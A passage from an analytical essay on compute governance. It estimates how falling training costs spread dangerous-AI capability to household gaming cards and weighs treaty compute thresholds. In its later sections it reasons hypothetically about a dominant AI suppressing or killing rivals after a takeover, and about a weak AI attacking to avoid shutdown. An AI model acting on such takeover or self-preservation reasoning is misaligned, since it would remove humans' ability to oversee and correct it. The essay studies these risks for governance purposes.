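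Households mostly own a different product, the graphics card. Peddie forecasts in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that 193 million separate graphics cards will be in use in desktop computers by 2030. Only the fastest come near 10^14 FLOP/s. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* reports that the top three desktop models in Nvidia's newest series had shares of 0.36, 1.06 and 1.14 percent among surveyed users of the games store Steam. If all 193 million cards had the same mix, about 5 million would be fast enough. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because Steam's users are gamers, many of them with laptops, and the calculation leaves out the best cards of earlier series.

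The last column below uses these estimates and shows how many owners there would be if hardware stayed as it is.

| Owner | Hardware | FLOP in a year | Years until it is enough, at 3-fold | Number of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 80,000 H100s | 10^27 | 0 | Perhaps 20 |
| University or small firm | 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4 | At most about 6,000 |
| Wealthy individual | 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 8 | At most about 360,000 |
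| Household with a top gaming card | 1 card | 3 × 10^21 | 11.5 | About 5 million |
| Household with an ordinary card | A card a tenth as fast | 3 × 10^20 | 14 | Up to 190 million |
| Almost any PC owner | Graphics a hundredth as fast | 3 × 10^19 | 16 | Up to 3 billion |

The figure for PCs comes from Peddie, whose firm expects about 3 billion graphics processors of all kinds to be in use by 2029, most of them built into a computer's main chip. The ceilings for the AI chips are out of date because total capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the shares have not changed, the ceilings are now roughly two and a half times as high. Epoch AI also compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, which only roughly matches their speed in training.

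The number of capable owners jumps once a single gaming card is enough to train dangerous AI. Until then, a fixed stock of AI chips limits the number, so halving the compute each owner needs can at most double the number of owners. Gaming cards are a separate stock, and people already have them at home. Five million top cards have only about a sixteenth of the computing power of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but they belong to millions of people instead of a few thousand organisations. After another four or five years at the threefold rate, the number of owners could rise from millions to billions. A coalition that can check 6,000 sites may find it very hard to check 360,000, and would need completely different methods to check five million homes.

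### Cheaper chips and a halt in production

The calculation so far assumes that hardware does not improve. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a fixed budget buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. If gaming cards improve at the same pace, the hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, and the formula becomes T = log G / log(1.3 × a).

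| Yearly fall in required compute | Years, hardware unchanged | Years, hardware improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 48 | 24 |
| 2-fold | 18 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| 10-fold | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Better chips halve the slowest timetable, where hardware and algorithms contribute equally, but hardly shorten the fastest. Stopping chips from improving therefore gains a suppressor 24 years if algorithms improve slowly. If algorithms improve quickly, the suppressor needs the time most but gains only about seven months.

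The world's stock of AI chips grows much faster than 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's own AI chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025. But most of this growth comes from companies spending more. Household budgets have not grown like Google's, so 2.5 is the wrong growth rate to use in the formula.

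In 2026, compute became more expensive for small buyers. By May, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year. Graphics card sales fell 9.9 percent in the third quarter, to 11.2 million. In *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) attributes the drop to AI companies' demand for memory, which had pushed prices beyond what many buyers would pay. Peddie forecasts that yearly sales will fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028.

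Better algorithms may be partly responsible. Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains tend to raise total spending on AI compute, because they make large training runs more worthwhile and let AI take over more kinds of work. Spending rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for pre-training kept falling. Algorithmic progress thus reduces the number of chips a small project needs but makes each chip harder to afford. If a coalition stopped the frontier companies, they would also stop buying hardware. Memory makers would then have spare capacity, and gaming cards would probably get cheaper unless the coalition restricted those too.

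If a suppressor halted chip production, there would be no sudden influx of new hardware, but existing chips would last long enough for better algorithms to make many more dangerous training runs possible. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 35 percent would be left after ten years. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could at first perform about 250 training runs of 10^27 FLOP a year. If the required compute fell threefold a year, the surviving chips could perform about 5 million equally capable runs a year after ten years. At this failure rate, the number of possible runs would shrink only if required compute fell by less than about 1.1-fold a year.

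### A forecast from 2024

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave an earlier timetable of this kind in dollars instead of numbers of chips. Scharre started from an estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $50 million in 2022. He assumed that the compute needed for a given capability would halve every 8.4 months and that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.1 years, which together halve the cost about every 6.3 months. At that rate, training an equal of GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026, and any given capability would become roughly a thousand times cheaper within five years.

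The forecast for 2026 looks about right, or a little too cautious. Alibaba's small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does far better than GPT-4 on tests and probably took between 8 × 10^23 and 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One of Byrnes's critics estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $200,000. At that price, the Alibaba model would have cost $0.5 million to $1.6 million. A model that only equalled GPT-4 should cost considerably less. The comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it is, because Alibaba could distill stronger models and a small model knows fewer facts.

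Scharre's projections for the largest training runs have been fairly accurate too. He projected 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP for 2024 and 8 × 10^27 for 2027 if trends continued, which implies roughly 7 × 10^26 for 2025. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Companies have published too little since then to check the projection for 2026.

His forecast for developers cut off from new chips was much less accurate. He concluded that if American export controls kept all chips better than those of 2020 out of China, Chinese developers would soon be unable to afford frontier training. Algorithmic progress would still let them match frontier models two to three years late. In December 2026 the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. But the controls never came close to the perfect enforcement he assumed, so this is not a clean test of his reasoning. Epoch AI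 cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and buy them from Huawei.

A suppressor's restrictions can leave a rival far behind in total compute but still with plenty for one dangerous training run. China's 5 percent of the world's AI compute is about twelve times what the 10^27 FLOP training run in the example would take. Scharre expected limits on compute to slow the spread of capabilities without stopping it, and recommended controlling trained models as well.

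In his later projections, a frontier model that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031. The cost would fall more slowly if companies stopped sharing their methods or chips stopped improving. He cites an analysis in which physical limits end chip improvements sometime between 2027 and 2035.

### What an owner needs besides compute

Even if the required compute fell far enough, most people with a fast enough card could not train a dangerous AI with it. One obstacle is memory. According to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs*, 25.9 percent of surveyed Steam users had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory in July 2026. A common rule derived from the work of Hoffmann's team is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Under that rule, 3 × 10^21 FLOP would train a model of 5 billion weights, which would take up about 80 gigabytes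 in a standard training program. The owner could train a smaller model for longer, which is less efficient, or keep part of the data in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower.

Money matters less at this stage than at the earlier ones. A card drawing 450 watts for a year uses about 4,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs several hundred dollars in many countries. Failed attempts are a bigger problem. Scharre estimates that experiments and earlier runs brought the full cost of the largest models to around $100 million, twice the cost of GPT-4's final run. If a household project needs as much compute for experiments as for its final run, the threefold timetable grows by less than eight months. But a household could lose eight months of a year-long run to a mistake that a company with 1,000 chips could have caught in a short trial.

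Anyone can download enough filtered text to pre-train a model of that size, which would need about 100 billion tokens, or around 400 gigabytes. Post-training material is scarcer because companies keep many of their practice tasks and human ratings to themselves. Released models can generate only some of this material.

Lack of skill probably excludes the most people. At the first stage, hardly anyone can buy 80,000 H100s without also employing people who know how to use them, so nearly every owner has the skill. Among owners of gaming cards, the skilled share must be tiny. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1 percent of the 5 million owners could train a modern model and that one in a thousand of those would try to build something dangerous. That makes 50,000 capable people and 50 actual projects.

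The 1 percent would not stay fixed. Once somebody has published a complete working program, as Karpathy did with nanochat, other people need only enough skill to run it and fix what goes wrong, and a downloadable AI model can help with that. Skill could therefore spread while the required compute falls. Even if it didn't, a suppressor could not easily tell the 50 projects from the other 5 million owners, who have similar-looking cards and use them for games.

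## Whether a small project threatens a much larger AI

Premise 4, that anyone able to train a dangerous system is a danger the suppressor must prevent, depends on what "dangerous" means. Fifty people training powerful AI on gaming cards could cause a catastrophe if nothing stronger existed to stop them, but they might hardly matter if one AI already ran most of the data centres.

On an absolute view, a system is dangerous once it passes some fixed capability level, such as the ability to design a pandemic virus, whatever other systems exist. On a relative view, it is dangerous only if it can compete with the strongest existing system. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level, but they don't obviously help a small project compete, because the leader can use them too.

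### Better algorithms also help the largest spender

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on training. The state of hardware determines how many FLOP the money buys, f_h(i), and the state of algorithms determines the performance p that those FLOP produce:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

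As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. In the model, this is the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance, which is the performance effect.

Suppose a capability X initially costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. A company that spends $1 billion has X immediately. A firm with $10 million has it after four years, and a person with $10,000 after ten. But if the company still spends $1 billion in year ten, it gets a model that would originally have cost $100 trillion. The company therefore reaches any new capabilities between X and that model before the smaller developers do.

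By the time a smaller firm reaches a dangerous capability X, the largest spender may have a more dangerous capability Y, and may have used it to build defences against X. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the largest spender's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others a "critical period", in which governments can prepare.

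The model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only the models they train. In practice, the largest companies have raised their spending faster than others and now publish less about their methods, both of which widen their lead. Their lead narrows when a model's weights are released or stolen.

Both effects appear in the data from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which cover 809 language models from 2022 to 2025. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a harder version of the MMLU exam fell 50-fold. The best models kept improving over the same period, and compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the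 top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. That is probably too high, since it implies that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Even if compute grew less, it would still be a major cause of the frontier's advance.

### A lead of 10,000 to one

Suppose a dominant AI trains with 10^25 FLOP and a rival with 10^21, and both use the same algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rival needs 8.4 years to match the dominant AI's current system. By then the dominant AI's effective compute, measured by today's methods, has grown to 10^29 FLOP. It is still 10,000 times ahead because algorithmic progress multiplies both sides' effective compute by the same number.

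Algorithmic improvements that help more at larger scales would widen the larger side's lead. If it had 10,000 times as much compute and both sides switched from LSTMs to Transformers, its lead would grow to 10,000^(0.093/0.067), or about 360,000-fold, measured by the compute LSTMs would need for the same performance. This uses the scaling exponents measured on small models, 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers.

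The small project might have better methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient large developer got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers typically did. Even if the small project had that advantage over the dominant AI, it would still be behind by a factor of more than 160 in effective compute.

Board games give some idea of how much a lead in compute helps in a direct contest. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Over the range where more compute improved play, a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that playing strength also rises predictably with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

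Jones notes that the Hex result resembles, perhaps by coincidence, a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with 1/10,000 of its opponent's compute would win about one game in 10,000 in the toy model, and about one in 100,000 if the trend measured in Hex continued that far. Neither number is a forecast for a conflict between AI systems.

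In the toy model, the number of rivals also matters. Ten thousand small players, each with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute, together draw as many numbers as the leader, so one of them draws the highest number half the time, even if they don't cooperate. The estimated 5 million top gaming cards have about a sixteenth of the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If a dominant AI held all those AI chips and every card owner competed against it, one of the owners would win about one time in 17. A leader far ahead of any single rival may therefore still want to limit its rivals' total hardware.

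### The case that cheap models catch up

A constant ratio of compute matters less if extra compute eventually stops being useful. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that "meek" models, trained on a small fixed budget, will converge on the best ones. They start from a scaling law for the loss of a well-trained language model,

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

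where C is effective compute. One developer always spends $1,000, which at first buys 10^20 FLOP. The other also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Putting these figures into the equation gives the following losses.

| Years | Spending on the best model | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the best model | Gap |
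|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although one developer goes on to spend many thousands of times as much as the other. In general, if shared progress multiplies effective compute by R each year and the leader's spending grows by a factor S, the gap peaks after

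ln(1 + ln S / ln R) / (α × ln S) years,

where α is the exponent in the scaling law, here 0.155. With the flatter curve that Kaplan's team found in 2020, the peak comes after nine or ten years. The last row of the table is unrealistic, because $110 trillion is roughly what the whole world produces in a year, but the prediction doesn't need the spending to continue. If the leader's spending stops growing after five years, the gap hardly changes.

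The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the gap to the best model on a broad exam had narrowed remarkably among models that cost about the same to use. The gap seemed constant or growing among models with similar numbers of weights, a rough stand-in for training compute.

A small gap in loss may also not mean a small gap in ability. The paper calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The answer is about 13 tokens at the widest gap in the table and about 220 after twenty years, which is still only a paragraph or two. If the leader's compute stays 10,000 times the rival's, the part of the rival's loss that training could still remove stays 4.2 times the leader's, even as the difference between the two shrinks towards zero.

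*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a later paper by the same group (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that models always converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if it grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than log log C. Many skills can be measured in both ways. The paper illustrates this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, for a frontier model and a fixed-budget model that start level in March 2023. With the paper's constants, the frontier model would succeed at 98 percent of four-hour tasks in January 2030 and the fixed-budget model at 65 percent. Five years later, the figures would be almost 100 and 97 percent. But over those five years, the frontier model's time horizon would grow from 38 times the fixed-budget model's to more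 than 500 times.

Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat the human world champion at chess, and that more compute makes no difference to that result. The phone would still lose to a much stronger chess program. A government worried about its citizens is in the champion's position, so convergence is bad for it. A dominant AI is in the position of the stronger program, so what matters is whether it still wins.

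The larger AI would stop winning only if there were a limit to how well the contest could be played. Hex has such a limit, because a player can learn to play perfectly. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones's program did so in less than three hours on one gaming card, and further training gains nothing. Perfect play takes about seven times as much compute for each extra row and column, so on that trend, 10,000 times as much compute achieves it on a board only four sizes larger. Real conflicts have many more possibilities than Hex, and nobody knows where their limits lie. Pilz and colleagues point out that even at a limit, the side with more chips can run more copies of an equally good system.

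### When the weaker side can do great harm

A large lead offers little protection where attacking is much easier than defending. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, governments with far larger arsenals could not have prevented individuals from destroying cities. Bostrom argues that only a few people would do it, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

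The more harm each use of a weapon does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year of work. If they make a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they make a germ that can kill billions after one release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years unless policing became far more effective. He considers it an open question whether any such technology is waiting to be discovered. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the drawbacks of stronger governance.

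Biology is the most worrying candidate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One reason, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Training such models can also take little compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which a top gaming card could supply in 12 days. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but similar tools could help someone who has the materials and laboratory skill needed to make a pathogen.

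The balance is less clear in computer security. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender must cover them all. A defender with a better model can look for the weaknesses first and repair them, but this helps only organisations that install the repairs, and a hospital gains nothing from a superior defensive system it can't run. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations with little money and old software, which can't use AI well themselves when attackers use it against them.

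These dangers affect people and a dominant AI differently. A germ that kills billions of people doesn't infect computers, so an AI that no longer needed human workers could ignore it. Attacks on its software, chips and power supply would still threaten it. Some of its enemies could carry out such attacks without AI, because several governments already have nuclear weapons.

### A small system that improves itself or finds allies

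A home-trained AI might try to catch up by doing AI research. With one ten-thousandth of the leader's compute, it would need methods 10,000 times as efficient as the leader's. That is more than the total efficiency gain for language models from 2012 to 2023, as estimated in Gundlach's earlier study. The leader would also have to miss all of these discoveries, even though it could do the same research with 10,000 times the compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect that automated research could widen the leader's advantage.

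A small project could still threaten a much larger AI through a discovery that depends more on luck than on compute. If a simple and vastly more efficient kind of AI exists, as Steven Byrnes believes, a small project could find it first. A dominant AI might also hold back from improving itself because a more capable successor might not share its goals. A less cautious rival could then gain on it. Both possibilities are speculative, but they give a dominant AI reason to watch small projects that do original research more closely than those that repeat known methods.

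A weak AI might also attack without a good chance of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down could prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. A weak AI could also misjudge its chances, or have a harmful goal much smaller than taking over the world. Such an attack might kill many people even if it never threatened the leader.

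People could also use a small AI to resist a large one. It would help most soon after a takeover, while people still operated factories, power plants and weapons that the dominant AI needed or that could harm it. During that period, a small AI that could find flaws in the dominant AI's software or organise sabotage could do damage out of proportion to its size. The threat to the dominant AI would decline as it replaced human workers with its own machines.

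### What governments would have to stop

A coalition of governments that halts AI development deliberately gives up the performance effect. Its own systems stay at the level they were at when the halt began, while the access effect continues for everyone who evades the halt. In the example with a 10,000-fold lead, the rival catches up after 8.4 years and then has the strongest AI in the world. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that the longer developers pause, the more people can build what the developers have agreed not to build. For such a coalition, the relative view becomes the absolute one, because the coalition is comparing the newcomer with systems that no longer improve.

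Governments could in principle keep a stronger AI for protection, but it would protect them poorly if they couldn't control it, and the usual reason for a halt is that nobody knows how to control such a system. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful and well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack can be easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good AIs enough. Defensive systems might need to read private messages or act on sensitive networks without human approval, and many governments would be right to hesitate to allow that.

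A country can also lack protection even when a strong AI exists elsewhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes states whose enemies use frontier AI while their own defenders lose access to it because of price, missing infrastructure or another government's export decision. A system is dangerous to these states, too, once it can get through their own defences. Premise 4 therefore holds for most governments, at least for capabilities that favour attack.

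### What a dominant AI would have to stop

The relative view better fits an AI that has taken control and keeps improving. If it gets the same algorithmic progress as its rivals, it can let them keep a fixed amount of hardware indefinitely, and a larger amount as its own grows. Falling compute requirements would then give it no reason to suppress ever smaller projects. It would have to remove large clusters and perhaps limit the total number of chips others hold, but it could ignore a household a hundred thousand times weaker.

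A larger AI's safety from small projects depends on a lead that it may not have at first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that an early lead in AI can become permanent, and quotes an Anthropic pitch deck's prediction that the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By Raschka's measure, the best downloadable model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. An AI that seized power with such a small lead would have serious rivals, and would need to stop them quickly or outgrow them.

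An AI that could tolerate weak rivals might still choose not to. If it valued its control of the future highly enough, even a one-in-100,000 chance of losing it could justify considerable effort to remove the last competitors. Destroying or confiscating their chips might be enough, though killing the chips' owners might take less effort. In either case the AI would be acting from caution, whereas Premise 4 is the stronger claim that its rule would fail if it left these competitors alone.

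## Computing limits that must fall each year, and the alternatives

A coalition that wants to stop dangerous training has to decide how much computing to allow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval above 10^22, and allows clusters larger than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that dangerous AI requires, these limits will eventually be too high, and the coalition will have to lower them towards the level of household computers. Premise 5 is that no other measure would let the coalition avoid this.

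### Why 10^24 FLOP and 16 chips

Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, or five years at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. A training run that large on an unmonitored cluster would therefore take so long that coalition officials might notice it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing a dangerous model afterwards may be too late. They set the ban slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because they did not consider the models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the coalition would be gambling that 10^24 FLOP is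 too little to train superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty starts, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that people discover illegally afterwards.

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to spare ordinary people. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to locate. MIRI concedes that officials probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16.

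*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests a stricter limit: monitoring anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Its online supplement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the limit at 16 and notes that this is twice the level the book calls clearly safe. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would make up for that twofold difference in less than eight months.

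The coalition would register the largest clusters first.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Deadline for registering all clusters this large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Under this schedule, officials find clusters of each size at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run. The schedule works only while the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP. If the limit had to fall to a third of its value each year, it would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, which 16 H100s could reach in 81 days.

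### How fast the limits would have to fall

Suppose the coalition wants to hold constant the capability that someone can reach on an unmonitored cluster. If required compute falls by a factor of a each year, the largest unmonitored cluster after t years can have

N(t) = 16 / a^t

A home computer has between a tenth and a third of an H100's computing capacity, so a limit that falls each year reaches the faster home computers before the slower ones.

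| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until the limit is below one H100 | Below a third of an H100 | Below a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 10.6 | 14.8 | 19.3 |
| 1.6-fold | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| 2-fold | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, the limit would be 1.8 H100s by the time the coalition expected to finish registering clusters of 16. Six months later it would be below one H100, a size that the coalition would never register under the draft.

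The limit above which training needs approval would also soon become a problem. MIRI set it at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the limit would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP after three years, which a home computer can perform in two to six weeks.

These timetables are much shorter than the 11.5 years it would take, at the threefold rate, for one gaming card to match a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The limits start far below 10^27 FLOP, so the coalition could keep them fixed for a while as better algorithms narrowed the gap. If today's methods would need 10^27 FLOP to train a dangerous system, a fixed ban at 10^24 FLOP would be safe for 6.3 years at threefold annual progress, 10 years at twofold and 26 years at 1.3-fold.

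But the coalition would not know how large its margin was. If the true requirement were 10^25 FLOP, the margin would last 2.1 years at the threefold rate. A cautious coalition would therefore lower its limits from the start rather than wait for a warning that might never come.

Some of the margin may already be gone. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2025, expecting a treaty to take effect a year or two later. Alibaba's small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, probably matched a near-frontier model of September 2025, and Alibaba may have trained it with as little as 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If so, the ban would now allow models roughly as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

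If many improvements help large training runs most, as Forethought argues, the limits might not have to fall as fast as the threefold row suggests. The 1.6-fold row, based on small experiments, may be more accurate for pre-training. Even at that rate, the limit would fall to the level of the slower home computers in 11 years, but Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt AI for decades.

### Who can lower a limit

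Under the draft treaty, the head of the coalition's technical body can immediately change the FLOP limits or the cluster size if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs approval from the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against political pressure to relax the limits. The rule protects limits that should stay fixed, but if a limit has to fall every year, either country can freeze it by refusing a single approval, and the frozen limit becomes more dangerous each year. Both countries would also have more reason to refuse each time, because each reduction affects more of their own firms and voters.

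*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, by contrast, proposes a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council can't agree on a new limit within 24 hours, a majority decides. No single country could block a reduction, but powerful countries may be less willing to join a treaty if other members can outvote them.

The technical body would also need evidence that a reduction was necessary. It could test whether models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP were becoming more capable. These tests would detect progress from better data and better combinations of approved methods, but less of the progress from secret methods, since the training runs that inspectors see may use only approved ones.

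Arms control has few precedents for a limit that must fall each year. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships. Neither cap had to keep falling to remain effective, because a 150-kiloton explosion did as much damage in 1990 as in 1974. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is a closer precedent, because it scheduled cuts in production in advance. An AI treaty could do the same, so that the limits fell automatically unless both countries agreed to stop the reductions. But the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that had substitutes, and computers have no comparable substitute.

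Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes much higher starting limits. The appendices to his essay *Keep the Future Human*, beginning with *Compute accounting technical details*, set out a scheme that would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. An international agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms. Hardware in fast clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would take 6.3 years to drop from 1,000 H100s to one, compared with 2.5 years from 16. The higher starting point would also leave much less margin if dangerous AI turned out to need less than 10^27 FLOP.

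The European Union already has a legal compute threshold that officials can revise. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties but no ban. The European Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the Act gives it, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so.

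The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has been hard to change in practice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dates from 2023, and tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Officials who want to regulate the leading companies would presumably raise it as training budgets grow, so that it again covers only the largest models. Officials who want to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's reach would lower it as algorithms improve, because 10^25 FLOP can now train a more capable model than it could in 2023.

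### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. A smaller model trained on better data can outperform a larger one. Post-training and longer reasoning can add abilities without raising the count of pre-training FLOP, and developers don't agree on what to count. MIRI accepts all these limitations.

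The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. Regulators can estimate compute before training begins and verify it from outside, and a threshold spares the many developers whose models are too small to matter. Officials then examine the models above the threshold more closely before deciding what their developers must do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly calls them "currently one of the best options available" for identifying models that may carry high risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked experts about 98 statements, found the experts divided over what role training compute should play, although they generally agreed that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes.

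This defence doesn't fully support a ban. When compute is only a first filter, other tests can catch a dangerous model that it misses. Under the draft treaty, however, people may train anything below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, so the threshold is the only safeguard for those runs. The compute limits and the research ban also depend on each other. Hooker's objection is weaker when research is restricted too, since compute would predict ability better if methods and data didn't change.

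Aguirre's accounting rules would fix one of the flaws by adding a teacher model's training compute to that of any model distilled from it. Nobody could then get around a legal limit by training a small model on the outputs of a huge one. Inspectors could apply this rule to a company that must show them its data, but it would do little about home computers, because inspectors wouldn't see the data used on them.

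### Taking the chips away

Scher and colleagues considered having the coalition destroy existing AI chips and shut down the chip factories, instead of searching for ever smaller clusters. A country that then wanted to build superintelligence would first have to rebuild a chip industry, which might take a decade or more and would be hard to hide. Their calculation assumes that algorithms don't improve in the meantime. They rejected the idea because they think monitoring is feasible and because people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

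If algorithms do improve, removing AI chips would delay only some of the possible builders of dangerous AI. Without data centres, nobody could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, which would rule out large companies, universities and wealthy individuals. But the time until a single gaming card is enough depends only on the card and the algorithms. At the threefold rate it would still be 11.5 years, and destroying every H100 would lengthen it only by slowing research.

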